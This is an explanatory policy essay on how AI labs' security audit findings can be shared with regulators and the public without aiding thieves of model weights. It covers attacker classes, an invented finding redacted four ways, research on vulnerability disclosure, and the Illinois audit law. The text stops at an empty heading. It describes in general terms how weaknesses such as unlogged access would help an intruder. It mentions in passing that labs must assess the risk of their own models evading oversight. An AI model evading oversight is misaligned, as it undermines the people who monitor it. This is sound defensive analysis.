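# How AI Labs' Security Audit Findings Can Reach Regulators Without Helping Attackers

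## What does a security audit of an AI lab find, and who would want to read it?

In a security audit of an AI lab, an outside party examines how well a company that trains the most capable AI models protects its systems and secrets. The auditor compares the lab's practices with a standard, a law or the lab's own promises, and records each weakness it finds. Legislators have begun to take an interest because the theft of a powerful model could hurt people who never dealt with the company, and Illinois has passed a law on audits of AI developers. But a complete list of a lab's weaknesses would also help attackers, so someone has to decide how much to share with regulators, how much to share with the public, and how to share it.

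The thing most worth stealing is the model weights. These are the billions of numbers that training adjusts and that hold what a model has learned, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. In a study of how to protect them, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, called weights the crown jewels of an AI company. The costs it cited show why: a reported $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to have a finished model process about 750 words. A thief skips the first bill and pays only the second. The thief also escapes the lab's monitoring and can run the model without restrictions. (Some labs publish their weights. RAND leaves those models out, since there is no point in guarding one copy of a file that anyone can download.)

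Besides model weights, labs have to protect customer data, computing capacity and unpublished research. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in the RAND report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that a stolen weight file gives immediate capability, while a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the computers and engineers to use it. A lab can keep weights on a few servers, but methods are spread through code, documents, chat messages and employees' memories. An audit that covers both will therefore produce findings about storage permissions and about who talks to whom at conferences.

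### Audits, penetration tests and breach reports

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes outside audits of AI labs with graded levels of assurance. It defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims, to provide assurance that the claims are accurate or that the organisation meets the relevant standard. So an auditor reads policies, interviews staff, samples access records and checks settings, and can report that a safeguard works or has failed.

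In a penetration test, the lab hires people to break in under agreed rules, usually against an agreed target. A successful test proves that a particular route worked, which is a narrower and more concrete result than an audit's. If the testers fail to get in, the test reveals little about the parts of the lab they didn't attack. Auditors use these tests as evidence. Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to see the results even where the lab has arranged the testing separately, so that there are no gaps between the audit and the testing.

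A company writes a breach report after a real intrusion, setting out what the intruder reached, when, and what the company has done since. A legal deadline often applies, and the first version can be thin because the investigation is still running. At least one hostile outsider already knows the weakness behind a breach report, but the auditor and the lab may be the only ones who know about an audit finding. An early leak of an audit finding is therefore worse in one respect, because it can reveal the weakness to an attacker for the first time.

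### The parts of a finding

A finding is one weakness that an auditor has recorded, with its evidence, its severity and a recommended fix. In detail it usually has these parts:

- the affected system, such as a particular server, account or approval process;
- the evidence, which might be a settings file, a screenshot, an extract from a log or a note of an interview;
- the steps to reproduce the weakness, in enough detail that someone else would get the same result;
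- a severity rating, often from low to critical, that reflects how easily someone could exploit the weakness and how much harm would follow;
- the fix, with a deadline and a person responsible for it.

A finding is open until the lab carries out the fix, which is called remediation, and closed afterwards. An auditor can test the fix by repeating the original steps to see whether they still work. Without that test, there is only the lab's word that the finding is closed. Even a tested fix may not stay reliable, because labs change their systems constantly. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

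### The readers

The lab needs every detail so that its engineers can fix the problems. The auditor needs the same details to defend its conclusions if the lab disputes them and to retest later. A regulator wants to know whether the lab meets its obligations and whether it told the truth about its security. Another RAND study, of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors, lists verification of compliance as one of four elements such regimes depend on, along with capable institutions, clear requirements and enforcement. Legislators want to know whether the rules work and whether the regulator is doing its job. The public needs enough information to judge the lab and the regulator, but rarely needs technical details such as server names.

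Other readers would use the findings against the lab, and rivals have an obvious commercial motive to do so. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six China-based AI firms of large-scale distillation of American models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another, needs no break-in, so the accusation suggests that these firms want American labs' capabilities but doesn't show that they would exploit an audit report. Foreign states may also seek the findings through insiders. US prosecutors have charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to the court filing, as reported in The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*,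 he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. These are allegations, and the filing as reported does not establish that he acted for a government.

How much a list of weaknesses would help any of these people depends on what they could find without it. RAND sorts attacks into five classes by the resources behind them, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use the same classes. The first two columns of the table below condense RAND's definitions, and the last is an inference from them.

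| Class of attack | Rough resources | What a leaked list of findings would add |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | A way in that this person would seldom find alone |
| Professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | A reason to pick this lab over an easier target |
| Cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with legitimate access | Much of the search saved; for the employee, a guide to what nobody monitors |
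| Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support | Less time spent exploring the network, so less risk of discovery |
| Top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, with state support | Few new routes, but a view of which ones the lab has noticed |

The gain is probably largest in the middle of the table, where attackers have the skill to use a finding but would have to spend a large part of their budget to discover it. The gain in the bottom class is not negligible, though. Experts consulted by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues (20 took part in the main exercise) rated several ways of stealing research methods as feasible even for amateurs. These included using exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because such attacks rely on the defender's mistakes and take little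 skill. RAND's earlier study lists the same two routes for stealing weights, though weights are large files and harder to steal unnoticed.

### One finding in four versions

Suppose that an auditor visits a lab and finds that an internal service account (a login that software uses, with no person behind it) can read unencrypted model weights, and that the lab keeps no log of what the account does. The lab and all the details here are invented. The auditor's working papers might read:

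> Draft item 14 concerns the account that runs model evaluations, which has read permission on the weight store. We found its password in a shared settings file that the whole research group can open. We logged in from an ordinary research workstation, opened the first part of one weight file, and stopped. We did not need to decrypt it. The storage team confirms there is no record of our visit. They think four other accounts have the same set-up, but we have not yet checked. The account name, file location, commands and screenshots are attached.

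Anyone with a foothold in the research network could use this finding the same day. A regulator with it could check almost everything, including whether the auditor was careful. It also contains an unconfirmed lead about four more accounts. A regulator might mistake that lead for an established fact, and a thief would try the accounts without waiting for confirmation.

Before the auditor finalises the finding, the lab gets a chance to correct errors, a step that Brundage and colleagues recommend provided that the lab's objections stay on record. The full report, which is the complete audit report with the technical detail of every finding, might then have this entry:

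> Finding 14 is rated critical and remains open. A service account for model evaluation can read stored weights in unencrypted form, and the lab does not log its use, so the lab cannot determine whether anyone has copied weights this way. Four other accounts have the same permissions. Appendix C gives the steps to reproduce the problem. The recommended fix is to encrypt the weights with keys held in a separate system, withdraw standing access, and log every read. The head of infrastructure is responsible for the fix and has 30 days to complete it. The lab accepts the finding but disputes the rating, because the accounts work only from inside its network.

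The loose ends have gone, and so have the raw screenshots. An attacker loses very little by that, since Appendix C still holds the route. The regulator gains the auditor's settled view and the lab's objection to it. Brundage and colleagues would give a report in this form to the lab's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, with a lightly redacted version for other government bodies. If the regulator in this example gets the redacted report, with the sensitive passages removed, its copy might read:

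> Finding 14 is critical and still open, with a fix due in 30 days. Several internal accounts could read unencrypted model weights, and the lab kept no record of their use. The auditor confirmed this by direct test. The lab states in its published security policy that it encrypts weights and logs all access to them.

From this copy, the regulator can see that a published statement was false, ask the lab to explain, and follow up when the deadline passes. It can also compare the lab with RAND's benchmarks for protecting weights. Even the lowest of the five levels, meant to stop amateurs, includes best-effort encryption and an access log. RAND offers the benchmarks as guidance and says that they are not a compliance standard. The regulator can't check the severity rating, or whether the planned fix reaches every affected account. An attacker who stole this copy wouldn't learn the account name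 or the route, but would know that for the next 30 days the lab's weights are readable from somewhere inside, and that taking them would probably leave no trace in the storage records.

The public summary, a short account of the scope and conclusions without technical detail, might come out some months later:

> The auditor examined the protection of model weights against the lab's security policy and made one critical finding, about access control. The lab has fixed the problem, and the auditor has confirmed the fix.

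An attacker would learn almost nothing from this summary, apart from a hint that access control has been a weak spot. A regulator would learn little more than that the lab had one serious problem in a known area and fixed it. Each sentence is true, but most readers would be misled, because the summary omits that the lab could not tell whether someone had already taken a copy. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the auditor attest that a company's summary is fair. In this case the auditor ought to refuse until the lab adds a sentence disclosing that gap.

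### Open flaws, closed flaws and lasting facts

Some material in an audit report stays sensitive longer than the rest. Unfixed flaws are the most urgent. Until the lab fixes the evaluation account, an attacker could use any copy of Finding 14 as instructions. The danger drops sharply once the account is fixed, which is the main argument for delaying publication.

A finding can still help attackers after the lab has fixed it. RAND's list of 38 ways to steal weights includes attacks on flaws that already have a fix, because organisations are slow to install fixes or miss some of their machines. A flaw fixed at one lab may remain open at another that uses the same software. Attackers can also use several fixed findings in one area to guess where to look next. For example, someone who read that the lab had corrected five service accounts would have reason to look for a sixth.

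An audit also finds lasting facts about how the lab is built and defended, such as which teams can reach the weights, what the monitoring covers and misses, and which supplier runs the storage. A lab can't repair these in 30 days, because most of them aren't defects. In the invented case, evaluation software needs to read whole weight files from inside the research network, and this stays true after the lab has encrypted and logged everything. Where such a fact is a weakness, changing it can mean reorganising the company. The Indian Express reported that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many company projects, and that an executive had reassigned a quarter of the firm's production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026. For the highest protection levels, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe isolated facilities and government-standard vetting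 of staff, which labs would need to start planning years ahead. A report that describes arrangements like these can stay useful to a foreign intelligence service long after the lab has closed every finding in it.

### Where checking and attacking need the same detail

Brundage and colleagues describe a transparency-security trade-off, an idea from the study of arms control, in which the information that outsiders want as proof of compliance is often sensitive itself or hard to separate from information that is. They also want a second auditor with the full report and the same access to be able to repeat the key steps and reach similar conclusions, but an intruder with the same access could repeat those steps too. On model weights, RAND acknowledges that companies hold security information they can't responsibly share, and that policymakers still need to engage with them on how they manage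 the risk.

The conflict is sharper for some details than for others. The name of the evaluation account would help a thief a good deal but is almost useless to a regulator, who will never log in with it. The deadline, once it has passed and the fix has held, is useful to a regulator and almost useless to a thief. The missing log is much harder to classify. A regulator needs to know about it because encrypting the weights today does nothing about a copy that someone took last year, but while the finding is open, it is also the fact that a thief would most like to have confirmed.

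## Does publishing security weaknesses help attackers more than defenders?

Computer security specialists were arguing about this long before there were AI labs. People who work on encryption and open-source software say that there is "no security through obscurity", because outside experts find mistakes in anything they can inspect, and a system that relies on nobody knowing how it works is no longer secure once somebody finds out. People in the military and in intelligence say that "loose lips sink ships". Each slogan is right about some parts of an AI lab's audit report and wrong about others.

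### A cipher's design and a list of unlocked doors

In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs held that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". A former official at a National Security Agency centre said the working assumption there was that serial number 1 of any new device went to the Kremlin.

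The principle works because only the key has to stay secret. The owner can replace a key in seconds, and nobody can work it out from the design. Many people have to know the design, and engineers may need years to replace it, so relying on its secrecy is risky. Publishing it does the defender little harm and brings free scrutiny.

An unfixed audit finding is much closer to a system's key than to its design. In the invented case of Finding 14, someone who reads where the evaluation account's password is kept doesn't have to defeat any design. Publishing the finding also no longer brings the benefit of scrutiny, because the auditor has already found the flaw and told the only people who can fix it.

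Kerckhoffs's principle still applies to the lab's general arrangements. If a thief could get in just by learning that the lab encrypts its weights and keeps the keys in a separate system, the lab should change that arrangement instead of hiding it. The principle suits encryption better than monitoring, because a thief who knows which events raise an alarm can avoid them, and the lab can't fix that by changing a key.

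### Swire's model

In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the American law professor Peter Swire tries to explain when each slogan holds. He rates how much disclosing a piece of information would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. He rates each as high or low, without numbers, as the security blog Shostack + Friends points out in *Swire on Disclosure* (2004). Openness improves security when it helps defenders a lot and attackers little, which is how the open-source camp sees its own situation. When the reverse is true, the military camp is right to favor secrecy.

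Swire also allows for repeated attacks, with a variable, L, for how much an attacker learns from each one. A hidden trapdoor may catch the first burglar, but it becomes less useful each time a burglar escapes and tells others. Software is an extreme case. An attacker can get a copy of the program and attack it repeatedly without the owner noticing, so hiding a flaw may delay attacks only briefly. Surveillance is at the opposite extreme, and Swire thinks secrecy helps the defender a great deal there.

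An AI lab's network is somewhere in between. An outsider can't take a copy home and has to probe the live system, where any attempt may set off an alarm. Secrecy should therefore help a lab more than a software vendor, if the alarms work. Aitel (2004), of the security company Immunity, rejected Swire's conclusion that there is no logical or necessary difference between computer and physical security, arguing that people can easily tell when someone has stolen their chair but often can't tell when someone has hacked them. Model weights support Aitel's point, because the lab still has them after a thief copies them. In Finding 14 the lab keeps no log, so an intruder could keep coming back and learn a little more each time. L is highest for this finding, which is the weakness the lab would most like to hide.

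Swire did not write about audits of AI labs. Below are rough answers to his questions for the three kinds of sensitive content in an audit. Open flaws are split into two groups because their answers differ so much.

| Content | Publication helps attackers | Publication helps other defenders | What attackers can learn without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open flaw in the lab's own set-up | A great deal, until the lab fixes it | Hardly at all | Depends on the lab's alarms and logs |
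| Open flaw in software that others use too | A great deal, against every user | A lot, if users can protect themselves before a fix exists | Much of it, by testing their own copy |
| Closed flaw | A little at this lab, more wherever the flaw remains | Some, as a prompt to check their own systems | Much of it, if the fix is public |
| Lasting facts about the lab's defences | Somewhat, for years | A little | Some of it, slowly, through staff and suppliers |

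The answer depends mainly on who counts as a defender. If only engineers who could fix the problem count, secrecy is clearly better for unfixed flaws in the lab's own systems. But regulators, customers and the people whom a stolen model could harm also have an interest in the lab's defences. They can't fix the flaws, but they can press the lab to fix them. The value of disclosure to them therefore depends on whether that pressure works.

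In a follow-up, *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons*, Swire distinguishes an organisation's security reasons for secrecy from its commercial ones. A lab that asks a regulator to keep a finding secret will often have both, and has an incentive to mention only the security reasons.

### Does publicity speed up repairs?

Like AI labs, software vendors often learn of a flaw before the public does and have to decide how quickly to spend money on fixing it. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) examined whether disclosure changes that decision. An early version combined records from CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates reports of software flaws, with a commercial database. It concluded that early disclosure led vendors to release patches sooner, and that they patched flaws faster when CERT/CC had disclosed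 them.

Others have doubted that publicity makes vendors patch faster. The blog Shape of Code (2016) used the data, which cover 2001 to 2003, to plot how long flaws went unpatched, and the curve did not support this popular belief. But a raw curve can't settle the question, since people may report the most dangerous flaws privately, and vendors would fix those first anyway. Rescorla (2004), in *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, doubted a broader claim, that embarrassment makes vendors write more secure software in the first place. He found no good data for it and some anecdotes against it. Similarly, a lab might fix Finding 14 within a week of bad publicity but still keep passwords in shared files.

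Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, cite evidence that vendors lose market value when a flaw becomes public, which would explain why they hurry to fix it. They also cite a theoretical result that society is better off when a planner gives the vendor a limited time before publishing a flaw than when the flaw is kept secret forever or published immediately. The planner can shorten that time to push the vendor to act faster.

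This part of the software literature probably carries over best to AI labs, because it concerns the incentives of whoever has to fix the weakness. A lab also has customers and investors to lose. If vendors respond to CERT/CC in particular, that may be because it is an authority that follows up. In that case, a regulator that sets a deadline could get much of the same effect without publishing technical details. But confidential pressure can also fail, as it did at Silicon Valley Bank, where supervisors had recorded serious weaknesses that depositors didn't know about.

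### What happens to attacks after publication

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang begin with a model of the attacker's choice. Suppose that someone launches k attacks on computers picked at random. The expected profit is

> ρkn(1 − θ) − C₀ − ck

where n is the share of computers that have the flaw, θ is the share whose owners have patched it, and ρ is the value of each success. C₀ is the cost of writing or obtaining a working method of attack, and c is the cost of each attempt. Publication moves several of these at once. More people hear of the flaw and C₀ falls as attack code spreads, which means more attacks. But users take precautions, so n falls, and once there is a patch θ starts to rise, which means fewer. The model can't determine which effect wins.

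Most of the uncertainty disappears when the only target is a single lab, because n(1 − θ) is 1 while the evaluation account is open and 0 once the lab has closed it. The auditor has already warned the lab, so the only defensive benefit of publication is that the lab may close the account sooner. Publication still lowers C₀, just as it does for ordinary software, and ρ is the value of a whole trained model.

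Arora and colleagues measured the effect on ordinary software with 14 honeypots, decoy computers whose traffic is all suspect because they have no legitimate users. They recorded the traffic in nine periods of about a week each, between November 2002 and December 2003, and matched it against the signatures of attacks on 328 randomly chosen flaws. They detected attacks on only 44 of the flaws.

They then compared flaws before and after publication, using flaws that were still secret as the control group. By this method, publishing a flaw without a patch added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and releasing a patch for an already public flaw removed 0.48. A regression that accounts for lasting differences between flaws gives a much smaller increase from publication, 0.11.

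The larger figure deserves little weight because it seems to contain an error. In the period-by-period results, attacks on published flaws fall from 2.24 a day to 0.28 between two periods in January 2003, but the calculation includes this change as a rise of 1.96. Correcting it to a fall lowers the average from 0.74 to about 0.25, which is below the paper's reported standard error of 0.33. Attacks probably did increase after publication, but the increase is hard to distinguish from noise.

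On average, the first attack came 40 days after a flaw became public without a patch, but 16 days after disclosure when a patch came out at the same time. Arora and colleagues infer that attackers learn from the patch where the flaw was and count on users being slow to install it.

Arora and colleagues acknowledge that honeypots can't provide insight into attacks aimed at a particular organisation or attacks by its own employees. Honeypots record indiscriminate attempts on anything connected to the internet, so they would not pick up a state's attempt to steal one lab's weights.

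In *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, Mitra and Ransbotham (2015) analyzed 2.4 billion alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of attack, at 960 firms. The alerts date from 2006 and 2007, according to a course summary from Temple University. The study compared flaws that the discoverer made public immediately with flaws reported privately to the vendor or to security companies first. Immediate disclosure brought the first attack sooner and spread attacks to more of the firms, but the total number of attacks was about the same because attackers also gave up sooner.

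Ransbotham and Mitra (2016) attribute this to the defenders in a later article, *Should people who discover a software vulnerability make the information public?* Firms that knew about the flaw took countermeasures earlier, so the attacks stopped working and the attackers moved on to something else. Ransbotham and Mitra therefore decline to conclude that limited disclosure is better.

This gives AI labs little reassurance. A firm that faces the same number of attacks over a shorter period may be no worse off overall, but if the first successful attack copies a lab's weights, it doesn't matter how soon the attacks stop afterwards. Unlike the lab, the firms also needed someone to tell them about the flaw. The earlier start to attacks still applies to labs, though. The effect was also stronger in busy periods, and an audit report creates one by giving the lab's security team dozens of flaws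 to fix at once.

The evidence on confidential routes is more encouraging. Some schemes pay researchers to report flaws privately instead of publishing them, and critics feared that the people involved would leak the information. *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey) examined two years of alert data and found that flaws from these schemes were less likely to attract attacks, and that the attacks were fewer and spread less. So telling a limited group can work, and the EU and China hope for the same result when they require certain unfixed flaws to be reported to the authorities. However, a leak from a regulator might expose a lab's whole list of flaws, whereas a leak from a paid scheme might expose one flaw in a product.

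How much detail to release is a separate choice from when to release it. The Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 7*, a research report with the security company Kenna, covers exploit code, which is a ready-made program for using a flaw. When people published such code before there was a patch, attacks began 98 days earlier on average. Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development* reports that the study covered 473 flaws that attackers had used, and that companies took longer to fix flaws when the code was released early, even after the patch came out.

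These are correlations, and researchers may tend to publish early when a flaw is hard to fix or its vendor is unresponsive. Still, exploit code is the closest software equivalent of the steps for reproducing a finding, such as Appendix C in the invented audit. If ready-made code doesn't make even the firms at risk act faster, it is hard to see what the public would gain from Appendix C.

### Advertising something worth stealing

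All of these studies count attacks on particular software flaws. Ettredge, Guo and Li (2018), in *Trade secrets and cyber security breaches*, instead studied companies' disclosures that they had something valuable. Some listed US companies mention in their annual reports, called 10-Ks, that they hold trade secrets, without saying what the secrets are. The data cover about 7,500 companies over nine years, according to the American Accounting Association. About a third of the filings mentioned trade secrets, and doing so was associated with about a 30% higher chance of a breach.

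The increase is relative, so a company with a 2% yearly chance of a breach, for example, would have a 2.6% chance instead. The link was stronger for companies that were younger, had fewer employees or operated in less concentrated industries. Ettredge describes a trade-off for managers in *Disclosing trade secrets increases risk of cyberattack, study finds* (Diepenbrock, 2018): "More disclosure pleases investors, but also helps competitors". He adds that in this case it helps attackers.

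One objection is that companies with valuable secrets attract thieves whether or not they mention those secrets. Ettredge and colleagues tried to address this by comparing each company with itself over time, matching similar companies and using an instrumental variable (an outside influence on disclosure that should not affect breaches directly), and the result held. Some doubt remains, because a company may start to mention trade secrets in the same year it acquires one worth stealing.

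The warning about revealing value has little relevance to the best-known AI labs, because everyone already knows what they have. It may apply to smaller labs, which fit the description of young companies with few employees. Attackers also seem to respond to public information that contains no technical detail. A public summary that reports an unresolved critical finding about access control would reveal that the lab is both valuable and currently weak, however sparely it was worded.

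None of the studies above followed published audit reports. A direct test would compare organisations whose auditors publish their findings, such as government agencies, with similar ones whose findings stay private. Badly protected organisations tend to have both more findings and more break-ins, so the test would have to account for this. One way would be to check whether intrusions by a particular route increase in the weeks after an audit report describes that route.

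### The shrinking time to exploitation

The delays of 16 and 40 days in the honeypot data come from 2002 and 2003, and recent figures are very different. *The Broken Physics of Remediation*, a report by the security company Qualys, examines more than a billion records of fixes at 10,000 organisations over four years. The records cover flaws in a US government catalogue of those that attackers have used. The average time to exploitation was negative, which means that attackers typically had a working method before there was a patch. The exact figure is unsettled, because one copy of the report gives minus seven days and another copy from Qualys gives minus one. Qualys also traced 52 prominent flaws in full. Attackers had a working method for half of them before the public knew of the flaw, and organisations fixed 88% of the 52 more slowly than attackers exploited them.

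Qualys' sample comes from a catalogue that contains only flaws attackers have used, so it is weak support for the argument that secrecy no longer protects much. In the honeypot study, 284 of 328 randomly chosen flaws drew no attacks, and flaws like those would never enter Qualys' sample. Qualys also sells tools for finding and fixing flaws, so it has an interest in concluding that companies are too slow.

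The figures are most relevant to findings about commercial software that a lab uses, where the lab should assume that somebody may already be exploiting the flaw, whatever the auditor does with the report. They are much less relevant to a weakness like the evaluation account, which exists at one lab and has no public patch for anyone to study. For that kind of finding, what matters is how long the lab takes to fix the weakness after the auditor writes it down. Qualys found that as the number of critical flaws grew 6.5 times, the share still open after 7 days and after 30 days rose. A 30-day deadline like the one in Finding 14 may be harder to meet than it looks.

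Qualys writes that attackers increasingly work "at machine speed", though these figures don't separate attacks by AI systems from attacks by people with ordinary scripts. A capable AI system would mainly reduce C₀ in the attacker's profit formula, because it could turn a vague description into a working method with less skilled labour. If that is right, removing the technical steps from a finding protects a lab less than it used to. A redacted report that still gives the type of weakness and the part of the network would then need nearly as much care as the full report until the finding is closed.

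## What must AI developers hand to regulators and the public today?

No US law yet gives regulators a routine right to read the full report of an AI lab's security audit. Illinois will come closest, starting in 2028, but its officials will receive a copy that the lab has already redacted. European officials are entitled to more detail, although most of it comes from documents that labs write about themselves. The US federal government relies on a voluntary accord, under which an outside auditor's report goes to the audited company's board.

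### What the Illinois auditor checks

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315, Public Act 104-0538) on 7 July 2026. According to *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm Latham & Watkins, it is the first US law to require outside audits of large AI developers. It applies to "large frontier developers", companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each company must commission an audit every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first meets that definition, whichever is later. The company chooses and pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the payment may not depend on the result.

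The auditor has to determine whether the lab complied with section 10 of the Act, which requires the lab to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework describes how the lab assesses and limits catastrophic risks, which are roughly risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One of the ten topics it must cover is how the lab protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders or outsiders. The audit covers security mainly through that topic, and the ten topics don't include the protection of training methods.

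So the auditor mostly measures the lab against its own promises. In the invented Finding 14, a service account could read unencrypted weights and nobody logged its use. If that lab's framework promised encryption and complete logs, the auditor would probably have to record a material deviation, explain it and recommend a fix. If the framework promised only "appropriate access controls", the same account might not count as a deviation. A lab that expects an audit therefore has a reason to write a vague framework, though there are some limits. The framework must still describe how the lab incorporates national and international standards, and a lab that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

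The yearly audit does not require a penetration test. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary," including unredacted versions of whatever the lab has published under the Act. An auditor could argue that these materials include the results of the lab's own penetration tests, but a lab that never ordered a test has no results to share. The audit also does not cover the duty to report incidents (section 15) or whistleblower protections (section 20). It touches on incidents only because the framework must explain how the lab identifies and responds to them.

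The lab may make the auditor work on its premises, restrict note-taking, and forbid the auditor to copy, keep or remove materials. Raw screenshots and account names then never reach the auditor's own servers, where a thief could easily steal them. But an auditor without copies will struggle to defend a conclusion that the lab disputes a year later, and a second auditor can't easily repeat the work, which Brundage and colleagues would like to be possible. The Act requires the lab to keep the unredacted report for as long as a model is deployed plus five years, but has no matching requirement for the evidence behind it.

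Besides deviations, the report must contain a detailed assessment of the lab's internal controls, including which senior people are responsible for them, and an account of the auditor's methods and the kinds of information reviewed. Much of this describes lasting features of the lab, so it stays sensitive even after the lab fixes any problems. The report must also list everyone involved in the audit. Unless the lab redacts the names, attackers can use the list to find people to bribe or deceive.

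### What the lab has to publish

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report on its website. It sends the same redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security (the "Agency" in the Act).

The lab makes the redactions itself. It may remove what is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with other laws. In the published version it must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, so far as the reason for the redaction allows, and it must keep the missing text for five years. For Finding 14, an invented notice might read:

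> We have removed the description of one access control weakness from section 4, along with the auditor's recommendation and the date for the fix. Publishing these details would endanger our cybersecurity.

That would probably be enough. Readers would learn that the lab has a weakness it considers dangerous to describe, which would also be of some interest to a thief. They wouldn't learn that the lab can't tell whether somebody has copied its weights, or that its published policy was untrue. A more secretive lab could refer only to "sensitive details of internal controls", and an official comparing the two notices couldn't tell which lab had the worse problem.

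The lab in the example had 30 days to fix the account, the same as the limit for publication, and Qualys' data on slow repairs suggest that many labs would still have unfixed critical findings when they publish. Nothing in the Act allows a lab to postpone publication until it has fixed a finding, so redaction is its only protection. The lab never has to restore the redacted passage, even after the repair, when most of the danger from publishing it has passed.

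The Attorney General and the Agency are also entitled to access the report on request, but the same clause makes that access subject to the redactions that the lab may make for publication. The Attorney General could argue that the copy officials see on request should have fewer redactions than the public one, because only "necessary" redactions are lawful and a passage that is dangerous on a public website might be safe to show to two officials at the lab. The lab could reply that legislators wrote "unredacted" when they meant it, as they did for the auditor's access. Nobody can test the argument before 2028.

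Some company lawyers worry instead that regulators will learn too much. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports "may inadvertently become roadmaps for regulators" by exposing unresolved risks or gaps between a company's policies and its practice. Its summary of the Act mentions that the state gets the audit report but omits that the state's copy is redacted, and a redacted report is a much less useful roadmap. Cooley also advises companies to review the role of legal privilege, which protects confidential communications with lawyers. The audit provisions don't mention privilege, and labs that commission their most sensitive security reviews through lawyers may have a ground for withholding the results from the auditor as well.

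### What Illinois officials will hold

Anyone who broke into the state's files for the audit reports would find documents that the labs had already published on their websites. The advantage is that the Agency doesn't have to protect a secret collection of AI companies' security weaknesses, and one careless employee can't expose them all at once.

The drawback is that officials must take the lab's word for each redaction. An official who doubts that a passage would endanger cybersecurity can't read it to check, and no judge or inspector is routinely assigned to read it instead. The auditor knows what is missing, but the Act gives the auditor no part in approving the redactions or the public summary, which the lab writes. A lab could therefore remove an embarrassing finding along with the dangerous ones and leave it out of the summary too. This would be a legal risk, since the Act forbids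 materially misleading statements about compliance with a framework, but someone would have to discover the omission before the Act could be enforced.

The Attorney General might discover it from an employee or through a lawsuit in which a court orders the lab to produce the full report. The duty to keep unredacted text for years makes sense mainly for such cases. The penalties are modest, at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2% of a year's revenue.

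Illinois exempts unredacted audit reports and auditors' working papers held by the Agency or the Attorney General from its Freedom of Information Act. Labs never have to send either, so the exemption matters for copies that arrive through litigation, from an insider or by the lab's own choice. It would also reassure a lab that was considering showing officials more than the minimum. But the AI law's strictest handling rule, which requires officials to limit access to people with "a specific need to know", covers only reports about the internal use of models.

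Those internal-use reports are probably the most sensitive documents Illinois will receive regularly. Normally every three months, a large developer must summarise its assessments of the catastrophic risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. The summaries are confidential and exempt from records requests. The redaction clause covers only documents a developer publishes, so it may not apply to them. A summary describing how a lab monitors its models could interest an intruder as much as an audit finding would.

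Incident reports are also exempt from records requests, but officials may share them more widely, with the state legislature, the governor, other agencies and the federal government, after they "strongly consider" the risks to security and trade secrets. Employees' reports of danger or violations may contain more technical detail than anything the lab sends, but their exemption seems to contain a drafting error. It covers employee reports "made under Section 30", but employees report under section 20. Section 30 only states that the Act's duties add to those in other laws. A court may well treat this as an obvious mistake, but a whistleblower who described an unfixed weakness might not want to rely on that.

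Theft of model weights is often not reportable. Unauthorised access to weights, or copying them, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service had used the account in Finding 14 to copy a model and kept the theft secret, the lab would have no duty under this clause to tell Illinois. When a theft is reportable, the lab has 72 hours to report it, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

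Each year from 2029, the Agency must produce a report with anonymised and aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. It may add other information relevant to the safety of AI models, which could include patterns in the audit reports. It must also publish a list of the companies registered with the state, without the names and contact details of the people responsible for answering its questions.

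A company may eventually be able to meet Illinois's requirements by complying with federal rules. The Agency can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute if, among other conditions, it requires equivalent independent audits. The federal rules would then probably determine who sees the findings.

### California and New York

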